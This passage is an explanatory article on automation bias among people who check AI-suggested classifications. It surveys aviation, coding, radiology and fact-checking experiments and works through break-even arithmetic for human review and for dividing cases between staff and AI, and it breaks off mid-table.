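# Automation bias when people check AI-suggested classifications and compliance decisions

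## Automation bias and why a pre-filled answer invites it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion more than the available evidence warrants. It can arise wherever software proposes an answer and a person signs it off. For example, a compliance officer might decide which incidents her firm must report to its regulator. The left half of her screen shows an incident record with a description, some dates and an attached email. On the right, an AI has already selected "No" in a field headed "Reportable?", above a button marked "Confirm". She can open the email and compare it with the reporting rules before deciding, or she can just press the button. If she checks and agrees with the AI, the database will hold the same entry as if she had only pressed the button, with her name and the time next to it.

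The "No" on her screen is a pre-filled answer, meaning a classification that the AI has entered and the reviewer can accept or change. If the "No" is wrong and the email makes that plain, she shows automation bias by confirming it without opening the email. If the email were missing from the file and nothing else pointed to the error, she would have made an ordinary mistake. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical study that draws on the experiments, treats contrary evidence within the reviewer's reach as part of the concept. Evidence is within reach if someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort. An officer with four hundred records to clear in a morning may therefore confirm wrong answers without being biased in this sense, and the fault then lies with whoever set the workload.

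### Two errors from the cockpit

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where flight computers had taken over much of the monitoring that pilots used to do. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. By 1998 Mosier's group had defined automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

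The group distinguished two such errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, as the pilots did. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The compliance officer makes a commission error when she confirms a wrong "No". She would make an omission error if the AI also gave her a list of suspicious incidents and she never looked at the ones it had left off.

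Mosier's collaborator Linda Skitka measured both errors in one experiment, described in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, but they still gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 against 83.68.

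Those students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was really 94%. But students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds. A reviewer can apparently have only moderate confidence in a system and still leave the checking to it.

### Complacency, anchoring, defaults and aversion

Several neighbouring effects can produce the same click on "Confirm", and people often run them together with automation bias.

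Complacency is a failure of monitoring in which people detect fewer of a system's malfunctions than they would if they did the job by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Automation bias concerns the decision a person makes after seeing the aid's output. The two overlap considerably, since a reviewer who never checks the evidence fits both descriptions. But later work on prescribing and diagnosis, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found automation bias in people who had only one task, so an office's reviewers may be prone to it even if they have no other work.

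Anchoring is the tendency to lean too heavily on an initial suggestion, whether it comes from a machine or is a colleague's pencilled guess. There is some evidence that a suggestion has more influence when it comes from a machine. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which players of a trust game first judged from a partner's past choices whether that partner would cooperate, and then received advice. Among players who had judged their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

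A default is the option that stands if the person does nothing. It would have some influence even if the form preselected "No" for every incident and no AI were involved. Offices often strengthen that influence without meaning to, for example by requiring staff to write a justification for departing from the system's output but not for accepting it. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this makes the output the standard against which staff have to defend their own judgement.

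The compliance officer's screen combines an anchor, a default and a machine's authority, and nobody could tell from a single click which of them influenced her. The difference matters to whoever designs the screen, because leaving the field blank while printing "AI suggestion: No" beside it removes the default but keeps the anchor.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake often avoid or override it, even when it outperforms them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a study of people checking AI suggestions, calls accepting a wrong suggestion undercorrection and rejecting a right one overcorrection. A campaign to make reviewers more suspicious may reduce undercorrection but increase overcorrection, so how often reviewers disagree with the AI is a poor measure of how well they check its suggestions.

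### Why checking differs from deciding

To classify the incident from scratch, the officer has to read the record, pick out the relevant facts and compare them with the definition of a reportable incident. She can do this badly, but she can hardly do it without looking at the evidence. When the answer is pre-filled, her task is to find a reason against it. She can stop at any moment and still have a complete form, and the less she looks, the fewer reasons she finds. If the pre-filled answer is "No", she may take a fact that fits it as confirmation, even if the fact fits "Yes" equally well.

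Long before AI suggested classifications, statistical offices knew that showing checkers an answer can make them miss errors. When a clerk turns written answers into category codes, a second clerk can verify the work in two ways. In dependent verification, the second clerk sees the first code and looks for errors. In independent verification, the second clerk codes the case afresh, and the office compares the results. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports that checkers who saw the first code missed at least half of the errors. Independent verification finds more errors, but it costs more, is harder to run and introduces errors of its own. Eckman and Kreuter also demonstrated confirmation bias in staff who update an existing list of housing units.

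The evidence is mixed. Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, compared verification methods at the US National Center for Health Statistics, where coders assigned numbers to medical conditions on death certificates. Their best estimate of the original coders' error rate, from experts who coded without seeing any earlier work, was 4.27%. Experts who could see two earlier sets of codes put it at 3.05%. Some of that gap may come from cases where two codes were defensible, but it suggests that expertise alone does not prevent automation bias. Ordinary dependent verifiers, however, estimated the rate at 3.67%, almost the same as the 3.75% from the office's three-way independent system. Harris and French had not expected them to do so well and pointed to the study's conditions. These verifiers knew they were working on a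 special project and that someone would review their work, whereas verifiers in earlier years had known that almost nobody would. Harris and French doubted that an office could reproduce those conditions day to day without losing the savings that make dependent verification attractive.

Lyberg and colleagues looked for the causes in social psychology and proposed four principles, which Beck and colleagues have since applied to AI suggestions.

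1. *People try to save mental effort.* Accepting the officer's "No" takes one click. Rejecting it means reading the email, finding the rule and perhaps filling in another box.
2. *People decide by rules of thumb.* If the first few suggestions of the morning were right, the officer may settle on "it's usually fine" and stop weighing each record.
3. *Liking or familiarity can overrule reasoning.* A source that seems competent gets an easier hearing. In a 1998 experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, students rated the same reasoning as more objective and rational when they believed it came from a computer system than when they believed it came from a human adviser.
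4. *People expect logic in a system.* Faced with an odd suggestion, the officer may suppose that the AI picked up something she overlooked, and go looking for a justification instead of an error.

Beck and colleagues tested hypotheses from the first three explanations in an experiment with emissions reports. The fourth is plausible, but they derived no hypotheses from it because they had no way to observe what reviewers expected of the system.

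The first two principles mostly describe a reviewer who does not check the evidence, and the last two, one who checks it but still accepts the suggested answer. Researchers have disputed which of these explains commission errors since the aviation work. Skitka tested this by asking 70 students to imagine an engine emergency in which the computer indicated a fault in one engine and the gauges indicated a fault in the other. The students knew what both sources showed and how reliable each was, and they made 18 choices under different combinations of reliability and risk. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their average was 0.01. The bias disappeared when both sources were equally visible, and Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges before acting.

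That result holds for students who were given exact reliability figures, which few reviewers ever have. Other evidence shows people deferring to an AI even after making their own assessment. In a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first on their own and then with an AI's help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they dropped their own assessment for the AI's. The switch improved 29 of these estimates. In the other 38, the expert had been right and the AI was wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues call failing to look at the evidence weak automation bias, and deferring despite having looked strong automation bias. Requiring reviewers to open the evidence before they confirm an answer addresses only the weak kind.

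### Three ways to divide the work

An office can classify a case in three ways. In *human-determined classification*, a person classifies the case without having seen an AI answer. In *AI-assisted classification*, a person makes the final classification after seeing the AI's answer, as on the compliance officer's screen. In *automatic classification*, the AI's answer goes into the record without a person deciding the case.

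A single process can mix them, and some did so before modern AI. At the National Center for Health Statistics in the 1970s, a computer program took the coded conditions on each death certificate and selected one underlying cause of death. It could do this for about 95% of certificates, and specially trained coders handled the rest, which involved rare and difficult conditions. The Center had tested the program and judged it accurate enough to run without continuing checks, so no one had to confirm each answer.

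Most offices that buy an AI today are drawn to the middle arrangement, in which a person reviews the AI's suggestions. Beck and colleagues note that this can cut labelling work from weeks to days. The office also keeps a named person who answers for each classification, which managers, auditors and the people affected all tend to want. But the work goes faster because the reviewer does less of it, and nothing on the form shows her which parts she can safely skip and which part made her signature worth having. At the extreme, she produces an *unexamined outcome*, a classification recorded as a person's decision although nobody weighed the evidence for it. Automatic classification makes mistakes too, but anyone who reads the file knows that a machine decided.

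Adding a second reviewer may not expose the problem. Beck and colleagues point out that errors in AI-suggested labels tend to be more systematic than the errors people make when working alone, and that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when they all saw the same suggestion. If two officers confirm the same wrong "No", their agreement will look like corroboration.

### When the system is usually right

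Skitka's students scored higher with the aid than without it, even counting the wrong instructions they followed. This is the main argument for not worrying too much about automation bias. Suppose the AI classifies incidents better than the officer does. If she confirms only the classifications she agrees with, the office in effect records her judgement and gets more wrong entries than if she had confirmed everything. Even when she has seen contrary evidence, deferring looks rational if she has little confidence in her own reading and long experience of the system being right, and it seems odd to call a rational response a bias. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be the right policy where a system clearly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot verify.

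They begin their answer with a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, though he is not confident. The AI labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that its training data contain too few people with this kind of income, but he defers anyway because the system has generally been accurate. They argue that he trusts the system too much, even though he is unsure of his own judgment. Trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system can do in the situation at hand, and he had good reason to think the system handled this situation badly despite its general accuracy.

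Jovchevski and colleagues also argue against deference on grounds that would hold even if it didn't reduce accuracy. When a decision has grave consequences for someone, the human reviewer is there to justify it with reasons that bear on the case. A reviewer who deferred against the evidence can say only that the system has a good record, which is a reason to trust the system but gives the person affected no information about their own case. Jovchevski and colleagues even suggest that an error of this kind is morally more troubling than the same error by a machine with explicit authority to decide.

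The loan officer example is convincing, but it applies only to reviewers who know where the system is weak. The argument from justification applies more widely, though it is designed for high-stakes decisions and is much weaker for an expense category than for a disability claim. The argument from accuracy may well be correct for many routine classifications. Where it is, it supports classifying those records automatically and labelling them as automatically classified, rather than having an officer confirm them when her confirmation adds only her name.

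## Estimating how many wrong suggestions reviewers will catch

Whether the officer's confirmation makes the records more accurate depends on three rates. The AI's error rate, *e*, is the share of its suggestions that are wrong. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of those wrong suggestions that reviewers reject. The overcorrection rate, *o*, is the share of right suggestions that reviewers reject. When the only possible answers are "Yes" and "No", rejecting a wrong suggestion corrects the record and rejecting a right one spoils it. After review, the share of wrong entries is therefore (1 − *c*) × *e* + *o* × (1 − *e*). Without review it would be *e*. Review improves on the AI alone only if

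*c* × *e* > *o* × (1 − *e*)

In words, reviewers have to correct more entries than they spoil.

### An invented example with 1,000 records

In this invented example, an AI classifies 1,000 incidents and gets 80 wrong, so *e* is 8%. One team of reviewers works carefully, catching 60% of the wrong suggestions and overcorrecting 3% of the right ones. A hurried team catches 10% and overcorrects 1%.

| | Wrong suggestions left in the record | Right suggestions spoiled | Total errors |
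|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Careful review | 32 | about 28 | about 60 |
| Hurried review | 72 | about 9 | about 81 |

The hurried team leaves one more error than the AI would have left alone. The careful team does better, but more than half of its remaining errors are wrong suggestions that a person approved.

At three minutes a record, careful review takes 50 hours and removes about 20 errors, or about 2.5 hours per error. That is a good use of time if the typical error is an unreported data breach, but hard to justify if it is a taxi fare in the wrong expense category.

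The condition also becomes harder to meet as the AI improves, because *c*/*o* must exceed (1 − *e*)/*e*. If the AI is wrong 8% of the time, reviewers must reject wrong suggestions at more than 11.5 times the rate at which they reject right ones. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the ratio must exceed 99. The careful team's ratio is 20, so its review stops helping once the AI is right more than about 95% of the time. If the AI's accuracy rose to 96%, the same people, working as well as before, would correct 24 entries and make about 29 correct ones wrong.

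Errors rarely do equal harm in practice, although the calculation so far has counted them equally. A wrong "No" leaves an incident unreported to the regulator, while a wrong "Yes" produces a needless report. An office can allow for this by doing the calculation separately for the records that the AI marked "No" and weighting each kind of error by the harm it does. Suppose all 1,000 suggestions in the example were "No", and a missed report did ten times the harm of a needless one. Even the hurried team would then reduce the total harm, because it would prevent eight missed reports while adding about nine needless ones.

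When a form has more than two categories, a reviewer can reject a wrong suggestion and then pick another wrong answer, so *c* should count only the wrong suggestions that reviewers replace with the right category.

### What experiments have measured

Planners often don't know the catch rate in advance and may simply assume a value. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of US food-benefit payments in which an AI flags likely errors and staff correct them. The main scenario assumes that staff correct 80% of the real errors that the AI flags, and further runs try 60% and 100%. Varying the figure is good practice, but a compliance office should not borrow the 80% figure, because its reviewers have to notice problems that the AI missed, while benefits staff check cases where the AI has already pointed to a problem.

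For her task, experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions are a better guide. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for describing and grading breast findings. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

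The last column of the table combines the two measured rates, weighted by the test's mix of 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
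| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

By the break-even condition, the first two groups produced worse classifications than the suggestions they were checking, and the very experienced radiologists produced only slightly better ones. The very experienced group had only five members, according to the publisher's press release (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023), so its small advantage could easily be due to chance.

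There are good reasons not to treat these numbers as forecasts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls the experiment the clearest estimate of automation bias but warns against generalising its figures directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the AI. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers also acknowledged they had not compared these readings with readings made without AI, so we don't know how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misread on their own.

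A later trial had a better comparison group. From June to August 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the model's advice unaltered, and half received advice in which the researchers had planted errors on three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The doctors' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

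Those averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of a wrong suggestion. If doctors in the second group did as well as the others on their three cases with sound advice, they reached the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. The true catch rate is probably lower, because only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and the rest had no wrong advice to reject.

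Deciding whether a research abstract belongs in a literature review is closer to office work, because the only choice is to include it or not. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes preregistered experiments on this task with 977 people: Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees and Western professionals. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see AI recommendations, AI disapprovals or no AI input, and varied whether each abstract appeared with a prestigious journal's name, a less prestigious one or none. The AI's appraisals swayed decisions strongly and consistently in all three populations. Journal prestige had little effect, except that a prestigious name led people to include more irrelevant abstracts. These results are less useful as planning numbers than as evidence that automation bias isn't limited to medicine or to one group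 of reviewers.

A poor catch rate would improve by itself if reviewers learned from experience where the AI goes wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with practising doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

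In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients recovered and 20% of untreated ones did. The doctors treated 89% of the patients marked as highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both groups, but the average rating was 69.5 for patients marked as highly sensitive and 51 for the others. In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the right answer was zero. The doctors' average rating was 67.6 for patients marked as highly sensitive and 47.2 for the others.

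The doctors reasonably followed the labels at first, since they had no other information about the patients and no reason to doubt the system. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial and that doctors who knew the system was experimental might have weighed the evidence more seriously. The finding that matters for an office is that the doctors got feedback on every decision and still did not discover that the labels were meaningless. The compliance officer usually gets no feedback on a "No" that she confirms, unless the incident resurfaces months later.

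### Which errors reviewers catch least often

An overall catch rate can hide large differences between kinds of error. In the emissions-report experiment, Beck and colleagues found that people caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors they had to understand the reporting rules to catch. The lower rate is a concern for compliance work, where many of the important mistakes are misapplied rules.

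How many wrong suggestions reviewers catch also depends on whether the AI has raised a false alarm or missed something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten mammogram readers from England's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They first examined cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results, published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Of the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. Of 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it.

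So the AI's misses misled readers, but its false alarms apparently did not. A false alarm directs attention to a spot that an experienced reader can check and dismiss. When the AI misses a cancer, the reader gets no such prompt. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation only loosely. Readers looked less often at cancers that the AI had missed, but the difference was small (0.44 fixations per second versus 0.47) and may not explain such a large fall in detection.

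*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The study compared cases first read by an AI with cases first read by a radiologist. In both, a human second reader made the final decision. After an AI's first reading, the second reader raised specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, from 71.5% to 79.5%, but raised sensitivity only from 83.6% to 85.2%. This was a net recovery of about one in ten of the cancers the AI had missed. After a radiologist's first reading, the second reader raised sensitivity much more, from 84.3% to 90.7%.

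For the compliance officer, a wrong "No" corresponds to a missed cancer. It is often the more harmful error, and she has the least reason to look for it from what she sees on her screen.

False alarms can sometimes do harm, however. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers judged 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers judged 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. The numbers are small, but the mammogram readers' long experience may partly explain how readily they dismissed the AI's false alarms.

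Reviewers can be worse at correcting the same error when they are told it came from an AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately inaccurate score. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score was attributed to an AI rather than a person. An office that uses its catch rate from checking people's work may therefore overestimate how many wrong AI suggestions its reviewers will catch.

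A second AI brought in to catch what reviewers overlook may also miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that checked clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Each test paired a sound note with one containing a single flaw and measured how well the checker told them apart, with 0.5 equivalent to a coin toss. Eight checker designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was a false or altered statement, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing fact. Checking improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of the two methods that did this still found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

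People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which doctors caught omissions at roughly the same rate as other planted errors. A machine checker may therefore miss different kinds of errors than a human checker does, so an office would have to measure the machine's catch rate separately.

### Why a catch rate from one task does not carry over to another

The experiments suggest catch rates from about 20%, for inexperienced radiologists, to perhaps 60%, for the doctors in Pakistan. In the 1,000-record example, if reviewers wrongly change 3% of right suggestions, they must catch about 35% of the wrong ones to fix as many errors as they introduce. Because 35% falls within the range from the experiments, an office can't determine from published research whether its reviewers will fix more errors than they introduce.

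Much of the variation comes from the tasks. Anyone can catch a wrong digit by comparing it with the source document, but catching a misapplied definition requires knowing the definition. Reviewers also differ in experience and time per record. The researchers chose how many wrong suggestions to include, usually far more than a working system would produce. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the test suggestions were wrong, and in the doctors' trial, half of the flawed group's cases contained planted errors.

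Reviewers will probably miss a larger share of wrong suggestions when those suggestions are rare, because people tend to miss rare things. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have documented it in airport baggage screening and radiology. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. When 10% of the images showed blast cells, students missed an average of 51.1% of them. As blast cells became more common, students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

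The students had no AI suggestions, so this result may not apply to people reviewing an AI's work. But if reviewers respond to rare AI errors as the students responded to rare cells, the catch rate will fall as the AI improves. A test with many wrong suggestions would then overestimate the catch rate. The overcorrection rate would probably fall too, so the break-even condition could become easier or harder to meet.

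Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem. Epping and colleagues also took the majority verdict of seven students on each image. This usually reduced errors, but at 10% prevalence the majority appeared to miss blast cells even more often than individual students did. To see why, suppose three reviewers each independently catch a share *p* of the wrong suggestions. A majority of them then catches *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is less than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. The hurried reviewers in the invented example each catch 10%, so three of them would catch only about 3% by majority vote.

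The office could instead let any one of the three overturn a suggestion. If they still erred independently, that would raise the catch rate to about 27% and the overcorrection rate to about 3%. Per 1,000 records, they would correct about 22 wrong entries and change about 27 correct ones to wrong ones.

An office can estimate *e* before launch by having people classify a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers, then comparing their answers with the AI's. It can learn *c* and *o* only by observing its own reviewers as they work with its own records at close to their normal pace. Until it has those figures, it is safer to do the calculation with catch rates of both 20% and 60% and see whether the decision changes.

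### When reviewers reject good advice

Besides accepting wrong suggestions, people also reject or ignore suggestions that would have improved their work. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial in which some doctors could consult a language model and others used conventional resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model working alone outscored both groups. The doctors with access evidently left much useful advice unused.

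In the mammogram experiment, radiologists in all three groups also chose a different category about a fifth of the time when the suggested one was correct. Choosing among several categories leaves more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no decision, so an office would probably see a lower rate. But if reviewers in the 1,000-record example changed 20% of the correct suggestions, they would introduce 184 errors. The AI made only 80, so even catching all of them would not make up for the new ones.

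In other studies, people used AI suggestions well. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that cites its evidence and helps people check whether court filings meet the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who has not responded. Reviewers using the tool made 62% fewer errors about one required balance and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. They also worked 24% to 34% faster.

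Higher accuracy with the tool doesn't show that reviewers were catching its errors, because people can also become more accurate by accepting right suggestions on cases they would otherwise have got wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) separates the two effects, using 122 test questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two leading answers made people considerably more accurate on the 46 questions the AI had got right, but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 it had got wrong.

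The court study compares people who had AI help with people who did not, whereas the break-even condition compares reviewed suggestions with unreviewed ones. An arrangement can pass one test and fail the other. In the double-reading study, a human second reader raised accuracy from the AI's 74.0% to 80.8%, but radiologists who made the first reading themselves averaged 84.5%. An office choosing between automatic classification and review would have reason to add the reviewer, but if its staff already classified cases as well as those radiologists, it would have lost accuracy by bringing in the AI.

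## Choosing between human, AI-assisted and automatic classification

The break-even condition treats a batch of records as a whole, but an AI is rarely equally reliable on every record in it. If the software gives a probability with each answer, an office can use it to assign each record to the AI or the staff, whichever is more accurate on records of that kind. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out how to find the dividing line and tested their method on several thousand people. The August 2026 version of their paper also estimates how the line moves when a newer model replaces an old one.

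### Comparing staff with the AI at each level of confidence

The method starts from a calibrated probability, *x*, that the right answer to a yes-or-no question is "Yes". Of all the incidents that a calibrated AI rates 70% likely to be reportable, 70% are. If the office classifies automatically, it records the more likely answer, and its probability of being right is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. That is 70% when *x* is 0.7 or 0.3, and 50%, no better than chance, when *x* is 0.5.

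The other quantity is *V*(*x*), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing *x*. The office compares the two at every value of *x*. Where *V*(*x*) is higher, a person should decide, and where it is lower, automatic classification makes fewer errors. *V*(*x*) is below max(*x*, 1 − *x*) exactly where reviewers fail the break-even condition for records with that probability. An ideal reasoner would never do worse than the AI, since she could match it by copying its answer and do better whenever she knew something extra.

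An office can measure *V*(*x*) without finding out why its staff respond to the AI as they do. Laziness, distrust and overconfidence all affect the curve, but the method needs only the curve itself, which economists call a sufficient statistic. This assumes that a person's accuracy varies with the probability on the screen, but not with how the office words it or which other cases the office has automated. If that holds, the office can use a single curve to predict the accuracy of arrangements that nobody has tried.

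The shape of the curve also determines whether to show people the AI's probability. Suppose half the records have a probability of 30% and half 70%. If the office tells staff only that the average is 50%, their accuracy will be *V*(0.5). If it gives them each record's probability, their accuracy will be the average of *V*(0.3) and *V*(0.7). When the curve sags in the middle (is convex), giving the exact figures leads to accuracy at least as high as giving only the average. The curve could bulge instead if people stopped making an effort whenever the AI seemed fairly sure. Agarwal and colleagues cite Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's (2022) field experiment with recruiters, in which a less precise AI led to higher accuracy for this reason.

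### The fact-checking experiment

To test the method, the researchers had people judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o supplied the probabilities without internet access, and the researchers calibrated them against known answers. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy, and they learned the right answer after every statement.

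In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements with the AI's probability on the screen. They were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it. The curve of people's accuracy against the AI's probability sagged in the middle, so the recommendation under this method was to show the exact probability on any case left to people.

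The researchers used this curve to predict the accuracy of five policies. In September 2024 they tested all five on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each policy.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest and see the AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest and see only an average | 74.8% | 74.7% |
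| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see only an average | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results, but the gaps for the third and fifth policies were unlikely to be due to chance. People who saw only an average did better than predicted, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people. This violates the assumption behind the method, but not by enough to change which policies did best.

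The best policy, which let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people, beat full automation by 1.6 points and beat having people decide everything with the AI's help by 2.6 points. It also cut the average time spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, counting automated statements as taking no time. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases sent to them added only 0.2 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Those probabilities lay between about a third and two-thirds, so they gave fact-checkers little information.

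An office that automates the cases where the AI is confident can have people classify the rest unaided and lose almost no accuracy. AI assistance is more valuable where automation isn't an option. When people had to decide every case, seeing the AI's probability raised their accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, and showing it as one of three rough levels helped as much as showing the exact figure.

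### Why people gave the AI too little weight

On the confident cases, participants would have done better by following the AI more often, which seems hard to reconcile with automation bias. They might have underrated the AI or overrated their own research. To separate these explanations, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how far people's answers moved with each source of information and compared this with how far they should have moved. Overconfidence explained nearly all of the problem. Of the statements participants called definitely true, 16% were false, and of those they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1.

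People can follow an AI too little on average and still miss most of its mistakes. The hurried team in the earlier example did both. It accepted 72 of 80 wrong suggestions, yet it would have made slightly fewer errors by accepting every suggestion. In the fact-checking experiment, people also showed one element of automation bias, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. This seems to have harmed their own research only slightly.

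The task also created less opportunity for automation bias than the compliance officer's screen does. Participants had to enter their own probability on a slider, were paid for accuracy, and learned from each mistake. The compliance officer sees a pre-filled "No" and seldom finds out whether it was right.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of the probability of each abnormality. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but seeing its estimates did not improve their performance on average. Their readings improved when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability and got worse when it gave an intermediate one.

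The model that best fits the radiologists' behaviour combines two mistakes. They gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own, a pattern the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. An uncertain prediction could therefore pull a radiologist away from a sound reading while adding little new information. This second mistake is close to automation bias, because it means relying on the AI for evidence it doesn't have.

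Showing people an uncertain probability barely helped in the fact-checking experiment and did harm in the radiology experiment. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI", with each case going to either a radiologist or the AI. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested that it might help to train the AI to concentrate on information that people are not already using. For example, an AI that searched old correspondence for a compliance officer might be worth consulting on uncertain cases, even if one that rereads the incident record is not.

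### What a better model changes

GPT-4o was long out of date by mid-2026, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing it with GPT-5.6 Sol. They reused the 2024 curve for people's accuracy and combined it with Sol's calibrated probabilities for 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
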